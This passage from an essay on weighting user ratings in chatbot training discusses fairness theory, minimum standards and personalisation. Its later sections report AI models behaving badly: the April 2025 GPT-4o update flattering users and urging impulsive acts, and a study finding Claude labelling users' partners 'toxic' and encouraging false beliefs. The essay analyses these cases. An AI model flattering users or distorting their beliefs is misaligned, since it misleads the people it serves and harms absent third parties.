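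A developer therefore has to decide topic by topic whether the disadvantage is relevant. Parfit draws another distinction that could make this easier, between giving priority to people whose lives as a whole are worse and giving it to the most urgent needs, even if the person in need is generally well off. His example is a choice between subsidising seaside holidays for the poor and treating a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich. He sets aside the second view because it is so different from the Priority View, but it may suit a chatbot better. A developer could give extra weight to ratings of answers about chest pain or eviction without finding out which users are disadvantaged.

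### Making up for exclusion

The second argument concerns how a group came to have so little influence. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) suggests three questions for deciding when legislatures should make special efforts to include members of a particular group. Does something in the present process explain why the group has fewer seats than chance would give it? Do its members consider themselves able to represent themselves? Have dominant groups ever intentionally made it difficult or illegal for them to do so? If all three answers are yes, the group is a good candidate for such efforts.

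Applied to feedback, these questions distinguish groups that supply few ratings because they have little interest in chatbots from groups that supply few because they face barriers. The third question can apply even where no law stops a group from taking part. Mansbridge notes that discrimination against gay men and lesbians ran so deep that no law was needed to keep them out of politics.

The special efforts she describes bring a group closer to its share of the population, which makes them a correction for representativeness rather than compensatory weighting. India's constitution similarly reserves seats in the lower house of parliament for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, roughly in proportion to their share of the population. Only members of those groups can stand for the seats, but every voter in the constituency has one vote, so the reservation changes who sits in parliament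 without changing any voter's weight.

Past exclusion might justify going further for a limited time. Suppose disadvantaged people are 30 percent of users but had only 6 percent of the weight in the first five rounds of training. To bring their average over ten rounds up to 30 percent, they would need 54 percent of the weight in the next five. That requires a $c$ of about 2.7 for those five rounds, after which $c$ would return to 1.

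This calculation gives extra influence now to make up for influence lost earlier, which makes sense only while the old ratings still affect the chatbot. If the developer trains a new model on new ratings, there may be nothing left to correct. The people who get the extra influence may also not be the ones who lost it. The case for correcting present barriers is stronger, and that correction would be temporary. Mansbridge argues that special measures become unnecessary once reform and social change have removed the barriers.

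In practice, people can find it hard to agree that this has happened. India's reserved seats were supposed to last ten years from 1950, but Parliament has extended them repeatedly, most recently until January 2030.

### Knowledge of harms that others miss

Disadvantaged people may also know things that other users don't. Standpoint theory, developed by feminist philosophers such as Sandra Harding, holds that people in subordinate positions can come to understand aspects of society that dominant groups overlook. A wheelchair user, for example, is more likely to notice that a chatbot's "accessible" walking route includes a flight of steps. In most versions of the theory, this understanding comes from experience and shared reflection, so belonging to a disadvantaged group does not guarantee it.

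The weight this argument justifies depends on how much more accurate the group is. Suppose that wheelchair users correctly judge 90 percent of such routes and other people 60 percent. By the log-odds rule described earlier, wheelchair users should get 5.4 times the weight of others. The two groups should have the same weight on questions they judge equally well. The extra weight would end once other people learned to notice the problem.

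In *From Efficiency to Equity*, Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024) describe a related wrong, "epistemic injustice", the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers. They argue that a reward model should predict every user's preferences about equally well, and measure this partly by the model's error for the user it predicts worst. But a model could predict a wheelchair user's ratings perfectly and still give the answer that everyone else prefers.

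Giving a group extra votes may not be the best way to use what its members know. Mansbridge distinguishes two functions of a democracy. In deliberation, people try to work out which policies are good and where their interests conflict. In aggregation, they settle those conflicts by counting votes. She thinks deliberation should include anyone whose perspective could improve the decision, such as left-handed people when the subject is surgical instrument design, but that groups should have power in aggregation in proportion to their numbers.

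Pooling ratings is purely aggregation, so on Mansbridge's account a developer should give disadvantaged people only a proportional weight in the ratings, but should involve them in writing guidelines for annotators, choosing test questions and deciding what to ask raters. A wheelchair user's explanation of the problem with the steps gives the developer more information than a thumbs-down counted 5.4 times.

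Mansbridge argues that disadvantaged groups usually need proportional numbers in practice, although in theory one person could be enough to bring a perspective into a discussion. Members may develop new ideas by talking among themselves, and may be unwilling to express an unpopular view alone. Several members can also sit on different committees and show that the group's members disagree. Even proportional numbers may be too few for very small groups. A group that makes up 0.3 percent of the population would have less than half a seat on Sana and colleagues' 145-person panel, so one seat would be 2.3 times its proportional share.

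Mansbridge thinks this kind of presence matters most when a group distrusts the people in charge or when its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning nobody has fully put them into words yet. Many people's interests in how chatbots behave are probably still uncrystallized, and ratings are a poor way to discover them because users can only react to answers the chatbot already gives.

### Protection from prejudice

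The fourth argument is that some preferences should not count fully. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting "external" preferences, which, like Sen's "nosy" preferences, concern other people's lives. If a society counts them, how well someone does depends partly on how much others respect or like them.

In another invented example, 10 of a chatbot's 100 users want help writing speeches for same-sex weddings. Of the other 90, who will never ask for one, 35 think the chatbot should help and 55 think it should refuse. Under equal voice, it refuses by 55 to 45. Compensatory weighting would reverse this if the ten had a $c$ above 2. If the other 90 were split 70 to 20 against helping, $c$ would have to be above 5. The weight a group needs for protection therefore depends on how many people oppose it, and falls to 1 when the hostility ends.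 That weight has little to do with how poor or otherwise badly off the group is.

Discounting the prejudiced preferences deals with the problem more directly. If the developer ignores all external preferences, the vote is 10 to 0 in favour of helping, however many other people object. This also excludes the 35 supporters, because Dworkin's category includes goodwill as well as hostility. Harsanyi's utilitarianism leaves out only antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, so the supporters would still count.

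Harsanyi's rule requires the developer to know why people want the chatbot to refuse. Some of the 55 may despise gay people and others may have a sincere religious belief about marriage, but they all press the same button. If at least 45 have motives that Harsanyi would accept, the chatbot won't help. The developer could ask for reasons, but people would soon learn which reasons get their feedback counted.

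It is easier to find out who makes a particular kind of request. A developer could count only the ratings of people who ask for wedding speeches when deciding how the chatbot should write them. This would exclude most external preferences without examining anyone's motives. It would work less well for requests that affect other people, such as requests for insults about a minority, because the people making them may themselves be prejudiced.

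### Rights and minimum standards

Dworkin doubted that a political system could separate personal from external preferences in practice. He saw this as one reason for individual rights, which prevent a majority from deciding certain questions. A chatbot company could similarly adopt a rule that the chatbot helps same-sex couples on the same terms as everyone else, regardless of the ratings.

Such a rule has to be separate from the weighted sum of rewards, because otherwise a popular enough answer could override it. With the weights Han and colleagues used, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, a gain of 0.3 in helpfulness cancels a loss of 0.7 in safety. A company can keep the rule separate by testing each new version of the model against it and refusing to release any that fails.

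A minimum standard could also help in the dialect example. The company might require that the chatbot misunderstand dialect speakers no more than 1.2 times as often as other users. It could check this with a set of test messages, without knowing which users speak the dialect. The standard would protect a group of any size, whereas weighting with $c=3$ gives a group that makes up 1 percent of users only 3 percent of the weight.

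Whoever writes the minimum standards may share the majority's prejudices. Minimum standards also don't settle choices among options that meet them, such as which of several acceptable styles to use. Rights and standards are better than weights at preventing serious harm, but they cannot replace a rule for counting preferences.

Another option is to help disadvantaged people without changing how the chatbot is trained. Adler considers the objection that governments should use ordinary, unweighted cost-benefit analysis and leave redistribution to the tax system. For a chatbot company, the closest equivalent is probably cheaper access. A free subscription may do more for poor users than counting their feedback on the chatbot's tone three times, though it won't help if the chatbot cannot understand what they write.

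### Objections to group weights

A multiplier treats individuals unequally, and it can favour people who are not badly off over people who are. Suppose 20 of the 30 people in a disadvantaged group are badly off, and 15 of the 70 people outside it are too. With $c=3$, 10 people who are not badly off get extra weight, while 15 people who are badly off get none. Stanford's textbook chapter describes a general conflict between individual fairness, which treats similar people similarly, and group fairness, which aims for equal outcomes across groups.

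Dworkin replied to this kind of objection that treating people as equals doesn't always mean giving them the same thing. If one child is dying of a disease that only makes another uncomfortable, a parent who flips a coin for the last dose of medicine does not show equal concern for both. His reply is good when weights follow need, but it gives no reason to favour the ten people who are not badly off. A developer who relies on the Priority View should therefore measure individual need where possible and use group membership only as a rough substitute. Group membership is more relevant to the argument from exclusion, if people were excluded because they belonged to the group.

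Extra weight for a group can also work against members who disagree with its majority. Suppose that 18 of the 30 disadvantaged users want A and 12 want B, while everyone else splits evenly. B's share of the weight falls from 47 percent under equal voice to 44 percent with $c=3$, so the 12 who want B are further from getting it, even though each of them has three times the weight. Mansbridge considers the greatest drawback of choosing representatives by group to be "essentialism", the assumption that all members of a group share an essential identity. She notes that feminist organisations that appealed to "sisterhood" mostly expressed the concerns of white middle-class women.

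Weighting individuals at least requires no spokesperson for the group, and it keeps dissenters' ratings in the data. Giving each group its own reward model carries a greater risk of essentialism, because that model describes the group's average member.

Somebody then has to decide which groups qualify. Critics of group representation have asked why left-handers, redheads or Lithuanians should not have their own representatives. Mansbridge answers that any group should have a voice when its perspective or interests are relevant, so left-handers matter if a chatbot explains how to use scissors. She then uses her three questions to identify the groups that need special measures. Stanford's chapter lists several possible decision-makers, including designers, users, regulators and professional bodies. A company that decides alone may prefer groups that are profitable or politically popular. An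 outside body would have fewer commercial motives, but it would still have to make contestable judgements about history and disadvantage.

Disadvantaged people may also have adapted their preferences to what they expect to get. Sen argued that people living with long-term deprivation often learn to want only what seems achievable. Someone used to poor service may give a thumbs-up to a half-correct answer that another user would reject. With $c=3$, the chatbot would learn even more strongly that half-correct answers are good enough.

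This is a reason to be careful with thumbs ratings, but not to ignore the people who give them. A developer can show people a better answer next to the usual one, so that low expectations affect the choice less. It can also check separately whether answers are correct. Overriding poor people's stated preferences because they are poor would risk treating them as unable to judge their own lives, and wealthy people's preferences also depend on what they are used to.

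Weighting by group also puts privacy at risk, because a company would hold sensitive facts such as ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation for millions of users. A leak would do the most damage to people who already face discrimination, so they have the strongest reasons to withhold the information, but those who did would lose their extra weight. A company could limit the risk by asking a few thousand paid volunteers for these details and using their ratings to represent each group. Standards that it can check with test messages require no personal details from users.

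The last objection is that group weights would cause resentment and attract political pressure. Users who learn that their ratings count for a third as much as someone else's may stop trusting the chatbot or stop rating it. Mansbridge (2015), in *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, acknowledges that choosing legislators by background can distract citizens from whether they are able and willing to promote good policies. Users might similarly argue about who deserves extra weight instead of which answers are good.

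Extra weight can also outlast any good reason for it. Every US state has two senators, so Wyoming has almost 70 times as many senators per resident as California, based on the 2020 census. People in Wyoming are not generally worse off than people in California, but their extra weight is extremely hard to remove, because under the Constitution no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

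Weights that are easy to change have the opposite problem, because a new government can quickly drop them. In November 2023, the US government issued new guidance on analysing regulations that provided for distributional weights. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed regulations from March 2024. Under a new government, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed officials to revoke the guidance, and they did so in February 2025, less than a year after it took effect. They reinstated the 2003 version, which Adler notes does not mention such weights. Two months later, Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, also revoked the 2023 guidance on federal spending programmes and brought back the 1992 version.

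A chatbot company might reduce these problems by reporting which of its choices would have been different under equal voice. Users could then object to particular decisions, such as the one about eating meat, without having to reject extra weight for dialect speakers. Britain's HM Treasury similarly requires analysts to present weighted estimates next to unweighted ones, so that decision-makers can see what difference the weights make.

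## What changing the weights cannot repair

If every group of users prefers the wrong answer, no choice of weights between the groups will produce the right one. Suppose a chatbot can respond to a weak business plan with flattery or with honest criticism. Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ that prefers flattery, and give each group a weight $\lambda_g$ of zero or more, so that the weights add up to 1. No $p_g$ is below the smallest one, so

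$$\sum_g\lambda_g\,p_g\ \ge\ \sum_g\lambda_g\,\min_h p_h\ =\ \min_h p_h.$$

The weighted share is an average of the groups' shares, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest. If at least 60 percent of every group prefers flattery, its weighted share is at least 60 percent whatever the weights.

Suppose that, in the example of 100 users, 70 percent of heavy users, 60 percent of ordinary users and 65 percent of disadvantaged users prefer flattery. Flattery's weighted share is then 66.7 percent under usage weighting, 62.5 percent under equal voice and 63.4 percent with $c=3$. As before, training with $\beta=0.1$ would make almost every answer flattering even if that share were only 60 percent. Training for the worst-off group doesn't help either, because each group's own reward model scores flattery higher.

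The proof requires $p_g$ to be measured in the unit the weighting rule uses, which is a share of the group's ratings under usage weighting and a share of its members under equal voice. If a few heavy raters in each group love flattery and most other members dislike it, equal voice would repair the problem. A developer could also give all the weight to the individuals who prefer criticism, but a developer who selects people for giving the right answer already knows that answer and could train on it directly.

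### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, user approval helped a flattering version of GPT-4o get through both training and testing. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Each of the update's changes, including a reward based on thumbs ratings, better use of memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI thinks user feedback probably amplified the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

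OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before release, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Such tests at OpenAI use thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, so this one relied partly on the same kind of approval as the training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for this kind of flattery, usually called sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

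In its account, OpenAI does not say how it weighted individual users, and it does not attribute the flattery to heavy users. It gives no results by group, so outsiders cannot tell whether every group preferred the flattering version. Weighting each person equally might have helped if heavy users liked flattery more than others did, especially since short tests over-represent heavy users.

How much reweighting users could have helped also depends on the weight given to the rating signal. In the example above, suppose the main reward signal scores flattery 0.2 lower than criticism. The reward model fitted to users' choices scores it 0.69 higher under usage weighting and 0.51 higher under equal voice. If the developer takes a weighted average of the two signals, the result favours flattery once the users' signal has more than 22 percent of the weight under usage weighting, or 28 percent under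 equal voice. Equal voice lets the developer give the users' signal slightly more weight before this happens, but that signal still favours flattery.

None of OpenAI's announced remedies changes users' weights. The company is adding tests for sycophancy and has committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it might add an early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. That could catch problems sooner, though the volunteers would probably be less typical than randomly chosen users.

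### When users approve of conversations that may harm them

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, found a similar problem in conversations with Claude. It looked for exchanges with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead users to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Language models classified 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe type was potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

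The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held across subject areas.

In conversations with signs of actual harm, the share of thumbs-up was still above average when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when the user seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement. Signs of the second kind of harm often include regret, as when people sent a message that Claude had drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me". Someone who regrets a conversation can press thumbs-down, but someone who still believes a falsehood has no reason to, and changing the weight of that person's rating doesn't correct the belief.

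The study doesn't show that people would choose a harmful answer over a better one, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody rated an alternative. The people who rate conversations are self-selected. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of the classifications were within one severity level of a human's, so mild and moderate cases could still be confused. The researchers didn't report ratings by user group, so their results don't show that every group approves of such conversations.

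The researchers also tested a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. The model therefore did not favour such answers as strongly as the raw ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably discourage them. The classifications in this test were noisy, so the researchers treat its results with caution.

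Compensatory weighting could make this problem worse. Disempowerment potential was more common when users were vulnerable, for example because of isolation or a personal crisis. If disadvantaged users are in such situations more often, weighting their ratings more heavily would also add weight to approval given during a crisis.

A more promising remedy is to change when people give feedback. The researchers suggest training on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction, and having assistants check in with users periodically. A person who liked a drafted message might rate it very differently after sending it. The developer would still need a rule for weighting these later ratings, but they would contain information the first ones lacked.

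### People with no ratings to weight

Someone who has never used a chatbot has $N_i=0$, so there is no average loss to multiply by a weight. A developer can let similar users stand in for non-users, as in the earlier example where disadvantaged users got a weight of 1.9 to match their share of all adults. This assumes that disadvantaged people who use the chatbot want the same things as those who don't.

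In *Attention to Non-Adopters*, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that assumption. They interviewed 23 people in nine US states and surveyed 230 online (136 non-adopters and 94 adopters). Non-adopters never used chatbots or used them only about once every couple of months, while adopters used them at least a few times a week.

When asked to choose their three most important tasks, non-adopters were over four times as likely as adopters to include physical tasks and 60 percent more likely to include caring for others. Adopters more often chose writing, creative work and help with technology. In the interviews, more than half of the non-adopters mentioned domestic work, such as coordinating a family's schedules. Several wanted to use a chatbot but had nobody to show them how. Others struggled with typing or with health-care websites, and one had left a nursing degree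 partly because she was uncomfortable with computers. A chatbot's rating button cannot collect this information from non-adopters because they never reach it.

The survey also found that women, people in rural areas and people with less education were less likely to be adopters. These differences may not match those in the country as a whole, because the researchers filtered out some adopters to balance the two groups. The gender gap may not apply to ChatGPT, whose users were split almost evenly between men and women by June 2025, judging by their names. All participants were in the US, spoke English and could use the internet, so the study probably missed the people who face the greatest barriers.

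Paying annotators instead of relying on users does not necessarily bring in non-users. In September 2025, Zhou and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through Prolific and found that fewer than 5 percent had never used a chatbot. They contrast this with a national survey published in June 2025, in which 66 percent had never used ChatGPT. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since some people who had never used ChatGPT may have used another chatbot.

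According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 44 percent of US adults said in February 2026 that they use ChatGPT, up from 34 percent who had ever used it in the 2025 survey. The comparison is approximate because the wording changed. ChatGPT use ranged from 61 percent of adults under 30 to 19 percent of those aged 65 and over. The Next Web (2026) reports that 49 percent of the 5,119 people surveyed used some chatbot, so about half of American adults provide no ratings.

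Zhou and colleagues recommend giving non-adopters' judgements extra weight, but someone has to collect those judgements first. If 25 of 500 annotators had never used a chatbot and the developer wanted them to represent 51 percent of adults, each would need about 20 times the weight of an annotator who had used one. The effective sample size would fall from 500 to about 92. Recruiting more non-adopters would avoid most of that loss, and developers could interview them to find out what they need before anyone writes the test questions. Some people have good reasons for not using chatbots, and they may want something from AI companies other than more helpful answers.

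Chatbots also affect people outside the conversation. In the Claude study, potential false beliefs most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling, and potential distortions of moral judgement most often concerned people in the user's life. Claude sometimes called a user's partner "narcissistic" or "toxic" and told the user to leave. The partner had no chance to correct the story or rate the answer. Even if every adult used a chatbot and had an equal voice, users would still rate only their own conversations. A developer would have to protect absent people in another way, such as with a rule against diagnosing someone from one side of an argument.

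### Demands that one model cannot meet

Even if everyone affected gave ratings, those ratings would still conflict. Suppose two groups want opposite answers to the same question, and the chatbot cannot tell which group a user belongs to. If it gives the first group's answer with probability $\pi$, it gives the second group's with probability at most $1-\pi$. Changing the weights can change $\pi$, but raising $\pi$ lowers the maximum for the second group, so whichever group does worse gets its preferred answer at most half the time.

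Pooled ratings can also hide the conflict. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which one half has exactly the opposite tastes to the other. If one half prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(d)$, the other does so with probability $\sigma(-d)$, and the average is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-d)=\tfrac12.$$

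With one choice per person, a sharply divided population looks the same as one in which nobody cares. This holds for every pair of answers, however strong the preferences are.

Offering three answers instead of two can show whether users are divided or indifferent. Suppose half of users give short, medium and long answers rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Users still split evenly between any two answers. But if they choose from all three, only 12 percent choose the medium answer, compared with 33 percent if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, choices among three answers are enough to recover how tastes are distributed, even if each person makes only one choice. Their result assumes an unlimited number of users and rewards that depend linearly on known features of the answers.

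Knowing that users disagree does not show how much each type of user would gain. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that if a developer has to use one model, the best target is the average reward across types of user. It also explains that a developer cannot learn this average from anonymous choices between two answers. Some information about who made which choices is necessary, though even a little can improve the result.

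### Separate and personalised models

A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different people different models. Chidambaram and colleagues group people by taste much as MaxMin-RLHF does, but without assigning each person entirely to one group. They train one copy of the chatbot for each group on everybody's choices, weighting each person's choices by the probability that the person belongs to that group. They estimate this probability from how well each copy predicts the person's choices.

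Suppose two types of user are equally common, and the first type's copy gives each of a person's choices a probability of 80 percent, while the second type's copy gives each 40 percent. After one choice, the person has a 67 percent chance of belonging to the first type. After three, the chance is 89 percent, so each of those choices has a weight of 0.89 in training the first copy and 0.11 in training the second.

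If a developer still needs a single model, the same researchers propose minimising the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own best model minus the reward it gets from the shared one. This partly solves the earlier problem of comparing rewards between groups, since adding 5 to all of one group's rewards doesn't change its regret. Multiplying them by 5 also multiplies its regret by 5, so the developer still needs a way to put the groups' rewards on the same scale.

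A developer can train one model that responds to information about the user, instead of training several models. Wang, Peters and colleagues tested this approach at Apple in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026). In the usual version of their training method, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the batch's average. The new version compares each score with the past average for the user's group. If one group's answers usually score 0.8 and another's 0.3, a score of 0.5 is poor for the first group and good for the second.

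They tested the method on predicting which film a person would watch next, using the viewing histories of about 6,000 people.

| Training method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Comparison within each group's answers in the batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Inferring each user's hidden preferences | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
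| Comparison with each group's past scores | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Only the new method had a statistically significant gain in accuracy over the usual method. It barely narrowed the gap between groups, but the method with almost the same accuracy nearly doubled the gap. Sorting users into groups at random removed the benefit, so the method depends on finding groups whose tastes differ. The researchers also tested it on writing reviews and describing music, with mostly positive results. None of these tasks involved disagreement about how a chatbot should answer a contested question.

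It is not yet clear how much separate models add. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly evaluated these models before adapting them to individual users. If a shared model does as well as separate ones after that adaptation, sorting people into groups first may be unnecessary.

For matters of taste, personalisation could remove the conflict between the 100 users. Heavy users could have style X, ordinary users Y and disadvantaged users Z, and nobody's weight would affect anyone else's style. Bringing back GPT-4o for subscribers who preferred it was a crude version of this.

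Unequal participation could still affect quality. A developer can learn far more about a heavy user's tastes from 64 ratings than about a disadvantaged user's from two, so the chatbot might suit the heavy user better. Weighting can also matter within each type. Chidambaram and colleagues' published method adds up the loss over all of a person's choices, so the heaviest users of each type would have the most influence on that type's model unless the developer normalised their ratings.

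Personalisation does not prevent flattery either. A model trained on the thumbs ratings of someone who enjoys flattery would learn to flatter that person more effectively. The researchers who studied Claude suggest that remembering a user's values could instead help an assistant avoid distorting them. That assistant would learn from what users say matters to them rather than from what they approve of in the moment.

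### Choices that people still have to share

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls training on pooled preferences a temporary solution, but accepts that personalised systems must stay within universal standards. Someone has to set those standards, and people disagree about them too. Letting each user choose a model doesn't settle that disagreement, because one user's choice can harm someone else. For example, a user might choose a more permissive model to get help harassing a former partner.

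Wang, Peters and colleagues likewise think consistent behaviour may be better for factual information and safety-critical uses. They warn that personalisation could reinforce people's existing views, contribute to polarisation and make targeted misinformation easier. A company therefore has to decide which features of an answer may vary between users. Length and tone are easy cases, but a personalised description of an election could leave two neighbours without a common set of facts. The researchers recommend letting users see and change the group the system has put them in, or opt out of personalisation.

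Groups with separate models still compete for the company's money and staff. A group that wants shorter answers may need only a changed setting, but a group whose language the chatbot handles badly may need new training data. If the company can afford to improve only one language this year, speakers of the others will have to wait.

Finally, a new user still needs a working chatbot before the company knows anything about them. Unless the company asks newcomers what they want, it has to choose a default, and that choice again depends on how it weights its existing users.
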